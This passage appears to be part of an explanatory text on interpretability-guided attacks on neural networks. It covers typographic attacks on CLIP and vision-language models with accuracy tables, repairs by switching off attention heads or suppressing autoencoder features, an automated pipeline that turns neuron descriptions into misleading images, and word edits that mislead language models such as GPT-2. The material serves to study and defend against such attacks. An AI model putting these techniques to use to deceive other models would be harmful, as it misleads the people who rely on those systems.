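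They tested 99 models of the CLIP type, which had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. They also tested twelve larger models that combine a picture network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. These got the same two options in a written question. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a model that scores lower follows the note more often than the object.

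| Model | Type | Accuracy with the writing painted over | Accuracy with the handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 (OpenAI) | CLIP | 98% | 33% |
| ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | CLIP | 99% | 34% |
| ViT-B-16-SigLIP | CLIP type | 99% | 81% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7b | question answering | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34b | question answering | 99% | 85% |
| Gemma 3, 12b | question answering | 99% | 52% |
| Gemma 3, 27b | question answering | 97% | 82% |
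| Claude Sonnet 4 | question answering | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | question answering | 99% | 97% |

The model with the finance neuron, RN50x4, is among the most vulnerable. The 99 CLIP-type models lost an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy when the notes were handwritten and 36 when they were in the computer font. Larger notes reduced accuracy more. Large CLIP-type models were no less vulnerable than small ones.

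The training data made a big difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same design, ViT-B-16, and their accuracy with the handwritten word ranged from 68% to 92%. One model, trained on an unfiltered collection of pictures paired with text, scored 89%. Another scored 71% after training on only the pairs from that collection that an OpenAI CLIP model rated as a good match. CLIP gives a high rating to a picture that displays its own caption in writing, so the filter probably raised the share of training pictures that teach a model to recognise letters.

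Models that trained on more examples also tended to be misled more by the notes. The notes barely lowered the accuracy of some small models that trained on about 128 million examples, although these models were also worse at recognising objects, with about 90% accuracy on the painted-over pictures. Among the ViT-B-16 models, accuracy fell to 80% for one that trained on about a billion examples and to 68% for one that trained on about 13 billion examples of similar data. It seems a model has to become fairly good at recognising words before a word can mislead it.

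Question-answering models with larger language models tend to resist typographic attacks better, although Gemma 3 12b did worse than the 4b version. Telling a model not to be fooled by these attacks made hardly any difference.

These results don't show that the problem is nearly solved. The newest model tested dates from May 2025 and its successors may do better, but an unrelated word on a sticky note is a crude attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests printed stickers on household robots, reports that a method called SceneTAP misled advanced models even in physical surroundings. SceneTAP uses a language model to choose wording that suits the scene and a place where it looks natural. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *QuISE* (2026) for models that combine vision and language.

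### Switching off the heads that carry text

Hufe and colleagues looked for the parts of CLIP that let text in a picture influence its output. They studied vision transformers, a different design from the convolutional networks described so far. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. It keeps one more list, called the cls token, which gathers information about the whole picture. CLIP later compares this list with the labels.

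Attention heads move information between these lists. To update the cls token, a head gives a weight to each patch and to the cls token itself, and the weights add up to one. It then mixes their contents in those proportions and adds the result to the cls token. Every layer has several heads, and they can specialise. A head that gives most of its weight to patches with writing on them will add mostly information about the writing to the cls token.

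To find out when this happens, the researchers trained linear probes on the cls token after every layer, using photographs with a misleading word printed on them. Probes trained to identify the object improved gradually from layer to layer. For probes trained to identify the word, accuracy stayed low in the first half of the network, then rose steeply to more than 99%.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches went to the two rows with the text. In a picture with 14 rows of patches, a head with no preference would give those two rows 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, gave them far more.

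A high score could also mean that a head simply favours the bottom of the picture. The procedure for choosing heads guards against this, because it tests each one on photographs with words in random places:

1. Rank all heads by their share of attention to text.
2. Switch off the highest-ranking head by setting its contribution to the cls token to zero. If accuracy on the photographs with words doesn't improve, switch it on again.
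3. Continue down the list with the earlier heads still off. Stop when accuracy on ordinary photographs has dropped by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that didn't help.

This removed 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% of the heads in any of the five models. The table shows accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Its last column is for a much simpler defence, a program that finds the text in the picture and blurs it.

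| Model | No word added | Word added | Word added, heads off | Word added, then blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off the heads recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the added word. It raised accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points on the 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, so the method also works on real handwriting, which was not used to select the heads.

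The repair has little effect on ordinary accuracy. On the 100 ImageNet classes without added words, the models' accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction. The largest drop on any ordinary dataset was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. As intended, the models became much worse at recognising words. When they had to pick the right word from a list, their accuracy fell by between 8 and 30 points, so someone who needs a model to recognise shop signs can't use this repair.

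Blurring works better than switching off heads in all five models and loses at most 0.3 points on ordinary photographs. Hufe and colleagues note that blurring takes extra computation for every picture, while switching off heads is a one-time change. They also value their method for what it reveals about the model. But blurring seems the better practical defence when the extra computation is acceptable.

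They also tried the repair on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On a set of melanoma pictures, added text reduced accuracy from 84% to 62%, and switching off heads brought it back to 81%. On another set of skin lesion pictures, the repair recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

The researchers didn't test attacks designed to get around the repair. They argued that an attacker can't optimise text with gradients, which many attacks use to adjust a picture in small steps. This argument seems to overstate how secure the repair is, because Goh and colleagues found effective words just by trying them. An attacker could do the same with words, fonts and positions against a model with the heads switched off.

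### Suppressing features instead

A different repair removes text from the activations themselves. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a sum of features. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list with one number per neuron, and a strength that depends on the picture:

activations ≈ constant + sum over all features of (strength × direction)

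There are usually many more features than neurons. The autoencoder is called "sparse" because its training pushes most of the feature strengths to zero for any one picture, which makes each feature easier to describe. A feature can involve many neurons, each of which can also take part in many other features. San Francisco might have a feature in CLIP even if it has no neuron.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 7 and 5, and a feature for written text has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5. The feature accounts for 3 of the first neuron's activation and 4 of the second's. Suppressing the feature subtracts these amounts and leaves activations of 4 and 1. Both neurons still respond to the rest of the picture. This is activation steering, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, but with the feature turned down instead of up.

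Hufe and colleagues list *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) among the existing defences against typographic attacks. But they compare their own method only with Defense-Prefix and blurring, so their results don't show whether their method or the sparse autoencoder method is the better repair.

In principle, suppressing an autoencoder's features allows a more precise repair than switching off attention heads. A head that carries text probably carries all kinds of text, so switching it off affects "exit" as much as "$$$". An autoencoder might have separate features for written prices and written warnings, so a user could suppress only the prices. But the sum of the features only approximates the model's activations. And if a feature that seems to represent text also helps represent striped fabric, suppressing it will harm ordinary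 recognition too.

### Neurons, heads or training data

The attention heads and the finance neuron at first seem to be competing explanations. Goh and colleagues trace the error to neurons, such as the finance neuron, that respond to both a thing and its name. Hufe and colleagues remove most of the error without changing any neuron's weights, by blocking attention heads that carry information about text to the cls token.

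The two accounts are compatible if the heads carry the information that the picture contains "$$$" and a later neuron responds to it as it would to a piggy bank. The side effects of the repair fit this explanation. Word recognition drops sharply, while object recognition barely changes. Object recognition would be expected to suffer too if the only way to stop the attack were to disable neurons that also recognise objects. Writing and objects therefore seem to reach the cls token by largely separate routes, even if they activate the same neurons later.

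Hufe and colleagues found further evidence that the heads play a causal role when they adjusted them by degrees. Shifting the chosen heads' weight from the patches to the cls token weakened the attacks, and shifting it the other way strengthened them. The head with the highest score in ViT-B also gave extra weight to the patches in some ordinary photographs. Many of these contained watermarks or copyright notices, so the description "carries text" also holds for writing that was not added for the experiment.

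The evidence that neurons cause the error is less direct. Goh and colleagues raised the activations of some emotion neurons by hand and confirmed that the scores of the matching labels went up, but for the piggy bank they show only that "$$$" activates neuron 1330 and changes the answer. They don't report holding the neuron's activation fixed while adding the dollar signs, which would show how much of the change depends on the neuron. The repair doesn't fill this gap either, because Hufe and colleagues worked with vision transformers, whereas neuron 1330 belongs to a convolutional model.

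However, the heads explain only why writing influences the model at all, not why "meow" produces a Siamese cat and "trash" a waste container. To predict results like these, an attacker needs to know which words and objects the model treats alike, and the multimodal neurons provide that information.

In question-answering models, part of the cause lies outside the picture network. The LLaVA models in the table all use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, which on its own gets 34% of the photographs right. LLaVA gets 58% right with a language model of 7 billion weights and 85% with one of 34 billion. The picture network's output must therefore still contain information about the object, and the larger language model makes better use of it.

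A safer picture network doesn't necessarily help, either. Westerhoff and colleagues built a version of LLaVA around a network that scores 75% on its own, but this version scored 45%, compared with 55% for the original. It also did worse when the writing was painted over. They used only one small language model and didn't tune the training, so better results may be possible. Switching off heads may not carry over to LLaVA because LLaVA also uses the lists for the individual patches, and the repair doesn't remove the text from those.

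## Can misleading images be generated automatically from descriptions of neurons?

In the attacks described so far, a person had to work out how to change the picture. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt automated most of this work in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). Their program uses descriptions of CLIP's neurons to find words that should push the model towards a wrong answer. A language model then writes descriptions of scenes that include these words, and an image generator draws the scenes. People only have to discard unsuitable pictures at the end.

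The program needs a measure of what each neuron contributes to CLIP's output. Neurons in a vision transformer have no class weights that would show this directly, and the two obvious ways to measure it both fail.

### Why the obvious measurements fail

In each layer of a vision transformer, neurons come after the attention heads and work separately on each patch's list of numbers and on the cls token. When a neuron fires on a list, it multiplies a fixed set of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the list. CLIP compares only the final cls token with the labels, so a neuron directly affects the output only through what it adds to the cls token.

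This direct effect is small. An earlier paper, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023), replaced the direct contributions of all neurons with their averages over many pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in one CLIP model and by less than two points in two larger ones. The neurons directly add almost the same thing to the cls token for every picture, which does little to help the model tell a dog from a deer.

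The other obvious way to measure a neuron's effect is ablation, which means removing the neuron, usually by fixing its activation at its average, and seeing how the output changes. Ablation captures every route from the neuron to the output, but Gandelsman and colleagues argue that it reveals little about a single neuron, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others make up for the missing one.

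### How networks make up for a missing part

There are two reasons why losing a neuron may not noticeably affect a model. One is redundancy, meaning that other neurons already carried the same information. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that vision transformers kept a high accuracy even when 30% to 50% of their attention heads or neurons were removed at random.

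The other reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the network change what they contribute after the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a language model with 7 billion weights (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave the model the beginnings of factual statements and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then added more to the original answer's score than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower that score, lowered it less after the replacement.

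Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that rescales the network's final list of numbers. Removing a head tends to make these numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling magnifies what remains.

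The name "self-repair" suggests a backup that switches on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some neurons always work against an earlier neuron in proportion to its signal, so removing the earlier neuron also removes the opposition. They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, varied the strength of their signal, and measured what later units contributed:

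contribution of a later unit = baseline + slope × strength of the signal

A backup that switches on would leave the contribution flat and then make it jump. For 68 of 81 units, the researchers instead found a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 units, which means that they opposed the signal. (This proportion may not hold in general, because the researchers had selected units linked to words for truth and falsehood.)

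If vision models work the same way, self-repair would affect attacks as well as experiments that remove neurons. A trigger that raises a neuron's activation would also strengthen whatever counteracts that neuron, so the edit would change the output less than the neuron's own contribution suggests.

Vision models also show some evidence of compensation. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention with another way of moving information between patches. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times the total damage from removing them one at a time. Removing a single block did about as much damage as a random disturbance of the same size in the same place. A removal experiment can therefore measure how fragile a spot in the network is rather than what the removed part was doing.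 In DeiT-Small, a more ordinary vision transformer, removals did up to 4.2 percentage points more damage than random disturbances.

### Following a neuron through the attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues measure a neuron's second-order effect, which lies between its direct effect and the effect of removing it. When a neuron fires on a patch, it changes the list for that patch, and attention heads in later layers carry part of the change to the cls token. The second-order effect is everything the neuron adds to the output by this route.

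Three steps lead from the neuron to the output:

1. The neuron adds its activation at the patch × w to the patch's list, where w is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to the neuron.
2. A later head gives the patch a share of its attention, converts the patch's list with a fixed table of numbers V, and adds the result to the cls token.
3. Another fixed table, P, converts the cls token into the list that CLIP compares with the labels.

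Multiplying along the route gives the contribution through one head and one patch:

contribution = (activation × attention share) × (P V w)

The second-order effect is the sum of these contributions over all patches and all heads in later layers, counting the cls token as a patch. Only the first bracket depends on the picture. If the neuron has an activation of 3 at a patch that gets 20% of a head's attention, it adds 0.6 times the fixed list P V w for that head.

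The formula omits a neuron's ability to change which patches the later heads attend to and to activate or suppress neurons in later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues left both effects for future work.

They tested the measure on ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers. When they fixed the activations of all the neurons in layer 9 at their averages, accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. When they averaged only the second-order effects of the same neurons, accuracy fell to 29.6%. Removing this part of the neurons' effect did more harm than removing all of it because the rest of the network kept its original activations and so could not compensate.

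Self-repair would produce this gap. It also explains why the second-order effect is more informative about a neuron's role but less realistic as a forecast of what an edit will do. When someone edits a picture, the later layers respond to the change, so a neuron with a large second-order effect may change the answer only a little.

The neurons with the largest second-order effects were in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers that contribute most to the output. Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of the images. This helps an attacker, because a trigger can raise a neuron's activation a lot when the neuron is inactive on an ordinary photograph.

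### From a neuron to a direction, and from a direction to words

Because every head has its own table V, a neuron could push pictures towards different things depending on which heads carry its signal. In practice, one direction per neuron was nearly enough:

second-order effect ≈ strength in this picture × direction + constant

The direction is the first principal component of the neuron's effects, the direction along which they vary most. Gandelsman and colleagues calculated it from the pictures with the largest effects. When they replaced every second-order effect in a layer with an approximation based on this direction, accuracy hardly changed. The first component accounts for only 48% of the variation in layer 9, so the approximation is rough, but what it leaves out seems to matter little for classification.

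Using one direction per neuron works less well in the convolutional CLIP models, the family that includes the finance neuron. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, found that this lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy didn't drop when they used a separate direction for each combination of a neuron and an attention head. Some of these combinations also responded to something more specific than the neuron did. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its combination with a particular head responded most strongly to clothing with butterflies on it.

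CLIP places texts and pictures in the same space, so researchers can compare a neuron's direction with the direction of any word. Gandelsman and colleagues approximate each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of word directions:

neuron's direction ≈ sum over a few words of (coefficient × word's direction)

They choose the words from the 30,000 most common in English using orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the word that best matches the neuron's direction, finds the best coefficient for it, and computes the part of the direction that remains unexplained. It then picks the word that best matches that remainder, adjusts all the coefficients, and repeats until it has the required number of words. A negative coefficient means that the neuron pushes pictures away from that word.

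For one neuron, the words with the largest coefficients are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For another, they are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The second neuron is polysemantic, and an attacker can use this because a yacht in the picture might push the model's answer towards a kind of car.

These lists are harder to interpret than they look, because the four words are only the beginning of each description. The researchers needed 128 words per neuron to get close to the model's original accuracy. With 30,000 words to choose from, some of the 128 probably improve the sum's fit but have little to do with the neuron's role. Whole phrases, such as "photo with a lime garnish", gave better accuracy than single words in short lists, but not in longer ones.

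A more basic difference is that the word lists describe what a neuron does to the output, while the formulas of Mu and Andreas and the captions of MILAN describe the pictures that activate it. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore call the second-order method "output-centric" in *MICLIP*, which presents another way of describing neurons. An attacker who treats the words as triggers assumes that a neuron that pushes the output towards "yacht" also fires for pictures of yachts.

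The assumption is reasonable. For selected neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues show the pictures with the largest second-order effects, and the objects in them match the top words. Since the effect depends on the neuron's activation, these objects are probably real triggers. But the pictures can't confirm all 128 words, and the attack also uses words from far down the lists.

### The pipeline

Each attack involves a "shown" class, which is what the picture contains, and a "predicted" class, which is the wrong answer the attacker wants. For example, the shown class might be "cat" and the predicted class "dog".

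1. Subtract CLIP's list of numbers for "cat" from its list for "dog". The result is a direction, v, that leads from cat to dog.
2. Among the neurons in layers 8 to 10, select the 100 whose directions are most closely aligned with v, including those that point the opposite way.
3. Give every word a contribution score, remove words too similar to "dog", and keep the 25 words with the highest scores.
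4. Ask a language model, LLaMA 3, for 50 short image descriptions that mention a cat and as many of the 25 words as possible, but no dog. Discard any that mention a dog anyway, and choose ten of the rest at random.
5. Have an image generator, DeepFloyd IF, draw ten pictures for each description, which makes 100 pictures.
6. Look through the pictures and remove those that contain a dog or lack a cat.

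The contribution score in the third step combines how strongly a word features in a neuron's description with how much the neuron matters for the choice between the classes:

score of a word = sum over the selected neurons of (word's coefficient × alignment of the neuron with v)

In an example with two neurons, neuron A pushes towards "dog" and has an alignment of 0.5, while neuron B pushes towards "cat" and has an alignment of −0.4. The coefficients in the table are invented.

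| Word | Coefficient in A | Coefficient in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.4) = 0.38 |
| leash | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| snow | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.07 |
| yarn | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28 |

"Elephant" and "leash" have the highest scores, so the language model might propose "a cat on a leash next to an elephant". The leash is a sensible clue, since it appears in many photographs of dogs. The elephant has no such connection, and its score comes from sharing a neuron with dogs. (Gandelsman and colleagues also use "elephant" as an example of a word that pushes CLIP towards "dog".)

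Part of the elephant's score comes from neuron B, which supports "cat" and pushes away from "elephant". The formula counts this as an advantage, as if an elephant would make neuron B less active. But each neuron matters for so few pictures that neuron B would often be inactive already, and then an elephant could not lower its activation much. The score therefore probably overrates some words.

The language model's instructions are to replace place names with something visible. For example, "Paris" could become the Eiffel Tower or a sign saying "Paris". Some generated pictures may therefore contain writing, and CLIP is especially sensitive to writing. An attack that succeeds because of a sign is closer to a typographic attack than to one in which a yacht pushes the answer towards a car.

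### How often the pictures worked

Gandelsman and colleagues took five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each pair, CLIP had to choose between the two class names, and they counted how many pictures out of 100 it misclassified. They repeated everything three times and averaged the results.

They also ran the pipeline with words from other sources. One version used 100 random neurons, and another derived its word lists from the effect of removing neurons rather than from the second-order effect. A third used no neurons and took the words whose directions in CLIP were most similar to v. The table gives the results for four of the pairs.

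| Shown → predicted | Random neurons | Effect of removing neurons | Similar words, no neurons | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

For the fifth pair, horse to automobile, the second-order words succeeded with 5.3 pictures out of 100.

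The pictures for the random neurons, which serve as a control, also show the right object surrounded by unrelated things, yet CLIP almost never misclassified them. The errors therefore depend on the choice of words, not just on clutter. The second-order words fooled CLIP more often than the similar words for all four pairs in the table, so the neurons seem to supply information that an attacker couldn't get by comparing words alone.

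This last difference is doubtful for bird to frog because both results varied a lot over the three repeats. The second-order result averaged 8.0 with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the similar-words result averaged 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.9. Pictures drawn from the same description also tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 pictures from ten descriptions provide less evidence than 100 separate attempts. The advantage is much clearer for dog to deer, where the second-order result varied by only 0.5.

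Dogs and deer are both furry, four-legged animals, which may explain why CLIP was so much easier to mislead on this pair than on the others. On the other four pairs, CLIP answered correctly at least 92% of the time, even though the pictures were designed to mislead it. The word lists are therefore poor predictors of CLIP's answers. A word with a high score raises the chance of an error, but the object actually shown in the picture nearly always determines the answer.

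A low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can run CLIP, because they can generate pictures cheaply, test them and keep those that work. At a success rate of 5%, they would need about 20 pictures for each usable one. This is what Gandelsman and colleagues mean by mass production.

The test was also easier than a realistic one. With only "cat" and "dog" as labels, CLIP can't classify a picture as "elephant", so a picture dominated by an elephant might match both labels badly, and a small influence would decide the result. If "elephant" were also a label, CLIP might select it, and that would be no more of a mistake than "igloo" was for the corridor with an igloo in it. The written words that Goh and colleagues tested had to produce one particular label out of 1,000, and even "$$$" succeeded more often than the generated pictures did for any pair.

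The manual check ensures that the counted errors are real, because a picture with a deer in it would not count as a success for dog to deer. It also means the measurement isn't fully automatic. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report how many pictures they removed or whether the person judging knew which method had produced each picture. With only a few successes per hundred, a handful of borderline decisions could noticeably change the results.

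### Attack success as a measure of interpretability methods

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using their attack to compare interpretability methods, because a better understanding of a model should lead to better attacks. Their own table makes such a comparison. The language model and the image generator stay the same, only the source of the words changes, and the second-order effect ranks above the effect of removing neurons.

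A neuron explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong. Generating images from the explanation and counting how many the model misclassifies tests it without relying on how convincing it sounds. The attack also takes little work, since nobody has to optimise an image.

But the count depends on more than the quality of the explanations. A method that correctly describes a neuron with words such as "closings" or "advent" would score badly because image generators can hardly draw them. A method could also score well by finding ordinary clues, such as leashes for dogs, without revealing anything unexpected about the neurons. When most results are below 10%, it takes many more than 100 pictures to tell two nearly equal methods apart.

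Gandelsman and colleagues show heatmaps in which the added objects contribute most to the wrong answer and the object from the shown class contributes least. This supports the choice of objects, but it doesn't establish that the 100 selected neurons fired. Measuring those neurons separately would show whether the words were good triggers. If the neurons fired and CLIP still gave the right answer, they had too little influence on its output.

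*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that tests only whether generated images activate a neuron. It studies neurons in the visual system of monkeys, using a computer model of them called a "digital twin". A language model receives a hypothesis about what activates a neuron and writes 15 different descriptions of images that fit it. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, makes an image from each description, and the researchers check whether the digital twin responds as the hypothesis predicts. Running the same check on CLIP's neurons before counting wrong answers would show which words in their lists actually activate them.

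Images can also help to work out the description in the first place. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a system called MAIA lets a language model generate or edit pictures to investigate a neuron. The model could, for example, remove the yacht from a harbour scene and see whether the activation drops. A description that passes such tests should be a more reliable basis for an attack than a list of words calculated from the neuron's output alone.

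## Does the approach work on language models?

Unlike pasting an igloo onto a photograph, adding a word to a sentence doesn't cover any of the original. But it usually changes what the sentence means, so the right answer may change too.

### Sentence pairs and the word "nobody"

Mu and Andreas also applied their formulas to the model that classifies sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. This model is much simpler than a chatbot. It reads each sentence forwards and backwards and turns it into a list of 512 numbers. It combines the two lists with their difference and their product, giving 2,048 numbers, and passes these through two layers of 1,024 neurons each. The model learned the task from 570,000 sentence pairs.

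Mu and Andreas looked for formulas that describe when neurons in the last layer fire. Each neuron has one activation per sentence pair, so the program compares the pairs on which a neuron fires with the pairs that fit a formula. The formulas combine concepts such as "the second sentence contains 'nobody'", "the first sentence contains an adverb" and "the sentences share more than 75% of their words". The program ran on 10,000 pairs, and the researchers analysed only the neurons that fired on at least 500 pairs, because many rarely or never fire.

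Neuron 39 fires when the second sentence contains "nobody" and the first contains no adverb, no "hair" and no "'s". This formula scores 0.465, while the ten-term formulas for the image classifier averaged 0.099. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a region in a picture can partly overlap with a concept, whereas a word is either in a sentence or not.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful recipe, either. Neuron 473 scores 0.586 with a formula that requires a noun in the first sentence and none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the second. Most sentence pairs probably meet these conditions, and a neuron that fires for most pairs will match any formula that is true of most pairs. Mu and Andreas list this neuron's function as unclear.

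The class weights for neuron 39 show what adding "nobody" should do. Suppose a pair scores 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the added word raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 25. These numbers are invented, but other neurons in this model reach similar activations.

| Class | Class weight | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
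| Entailment | −0.117 | 3 | 3 − 2.925 = 0.075 | 84% | 21% |
| Neutral | −0.053 | 1 | 1 − 1.325 = −0.325 | 11% | 14% |
| Contradiction | 0.047 | 0 | 0 + 1.175 = 1.175 | 4% | 64% |

At an activation of 10, entailment would still be the most likely label, at 66%. Contradiction becomes more likely than entailment only when the activation exceeds about 18 (3 ÷ 0.164).

In the published edit, the first sentence, "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", contains nothing that the formula excludes. The edited second sentence, "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", is neutral because the first sentence leaves open whether anyone else is cooking. The model's answer is "contradiction", as the class weights predict.

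Another edit uses a neuron that fires for words related to couches and being indoors. When the researchers added "near a couch" to "5 women sit around a table", the model's answer changed from entailment to contradiction, although nothing in the first sentence rules out a couch.

Two further edits keep the trigger and change the first sentence. In one example, the first sentence described a woman reaching into a golf hole and the second said she was "sitting down". She couldn't be doing both, so the model correctly answered "contradiction". The researchers then deleted the part about the hole, which made "neutral" the right answer, but the model still answered "contradiction". They attribute this to a neuron that fires for "sitting" in the second sentence. In the other edit, they changed the location of two people from a station to a pool, and the model still answered that the people were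 inside. These two edits are weaker evidence about the neurons than the earlier two, because an unchanged answer could have many causes.

The neurons reflect patterns in the training data, where "nobody" and "sleeping" are the words most strongly associated with contradiction. A model can therefore often answer correctly by reacting to one of these words and ignoring the rest of the pair. This makes "nobody" a spurious cue, as fingers are for "band aid".

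The sentence model is easier to attack than the image classifier in one respect, because its neurons with the most reliable formulas are also the most promising targets. Mu and Andreas found a correlation of −0.60 between a neuron's explanation score and the model's accuracy when the neuron fires. A rule about single words is too crude for the task, so a neuron that follows such a rule closely tends to push the model toward wrong answers. The image classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated its well-explained neurons, so an attacker had to choose between reliable formulas and error-prone neurons.

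As with the igloo, the researchers picked these four pairs by hand and report no success rate.

### Prompts built from a circuit of attention heads

GPT-2 continues a text instead of choosing from fixed classes. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As in a vision transformer, each token has a list of numbers, and attention heads carry information from one list to another, but in GPT-2 only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the last token's list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

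*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) explains how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The explanation takes the form of a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a set of components, and connections between them, that jointly contribute to a behaviour. In this circuit, the components are attention heads:

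1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. These later heads, called name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

According to this account, the model identifies the recipient as the name that has not been repeated. The researchers exploited this by repeating the recipient's name too. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. A reader still expects Mary to receive the gift. As a control, they used prompts in which the extra sentence was about John.

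| Prompt | Average lead of the right name's score | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra sentence | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats the wrong name (control) | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats the right name | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

A lead of 3.55 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary" over "John", and a lead of 1.23 to about 3.4 to 1. The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would confuse the model. This experiment is stronger evidence than the "nobody" edit because the researchers measured the effect over a set of prompts and predicted which version would cause errors.

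The edit still failed to reverse the order of the names in more than three quarters of the prompts. The 23.4% is an upper limit on how often the model would continue with the wrong name, because a third word may outscore both. That seems to happen fairly often. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts of this kind at about 80%, which would be hard to reconcile with the 0.7% in the table unless most of its errors are other words.

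The researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand why the prompts work. The heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern that doesn't occur in the prompts the researchers used to work out the circuit. They could predict the direction of the effect from their explanation of the circuit, but that explanation doesn't account for every step.

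When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the right name's lead also fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This may be less of a problem for an input edit than for a removal experiment, since the other heads receive the same misleading prompt. The edit also differs from "nobody" in that its trigger is a relation between words, so no single word would be enough.

### From the trigger to the neuron, and from the neuron to the output

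As in CLIP's vision transformers, each neuron in a transformer language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a token's list. Researchers can estimate which words a neuron makes more likely by scoring its fixed list as if it were the model's final list. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses this method, called vocabulary projection, which gives each neuron something like a class weight for every token. The estimate is rough because later layers also respond to what the neuron adds.

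An edit works only if the trigger makes the neuron fire and the neuron then moves the output enough, so the two success rates multiply. Suppose a description is right about the trigger in six sentences out of ten, and the neuron changes the model's answer one time in ten when it fires. The edit would then succeed in about six sentences out of a hundred, even though the description is mostly right. Most research on larger models tests either the trigger or the effect, so the results are weaker evidence about edits than they seem.

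### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

In 2023, GPT-4 produced the first large collection of such descriptions, covering about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the descriptions failed to capture the behaviour of the vast majority of neurons.

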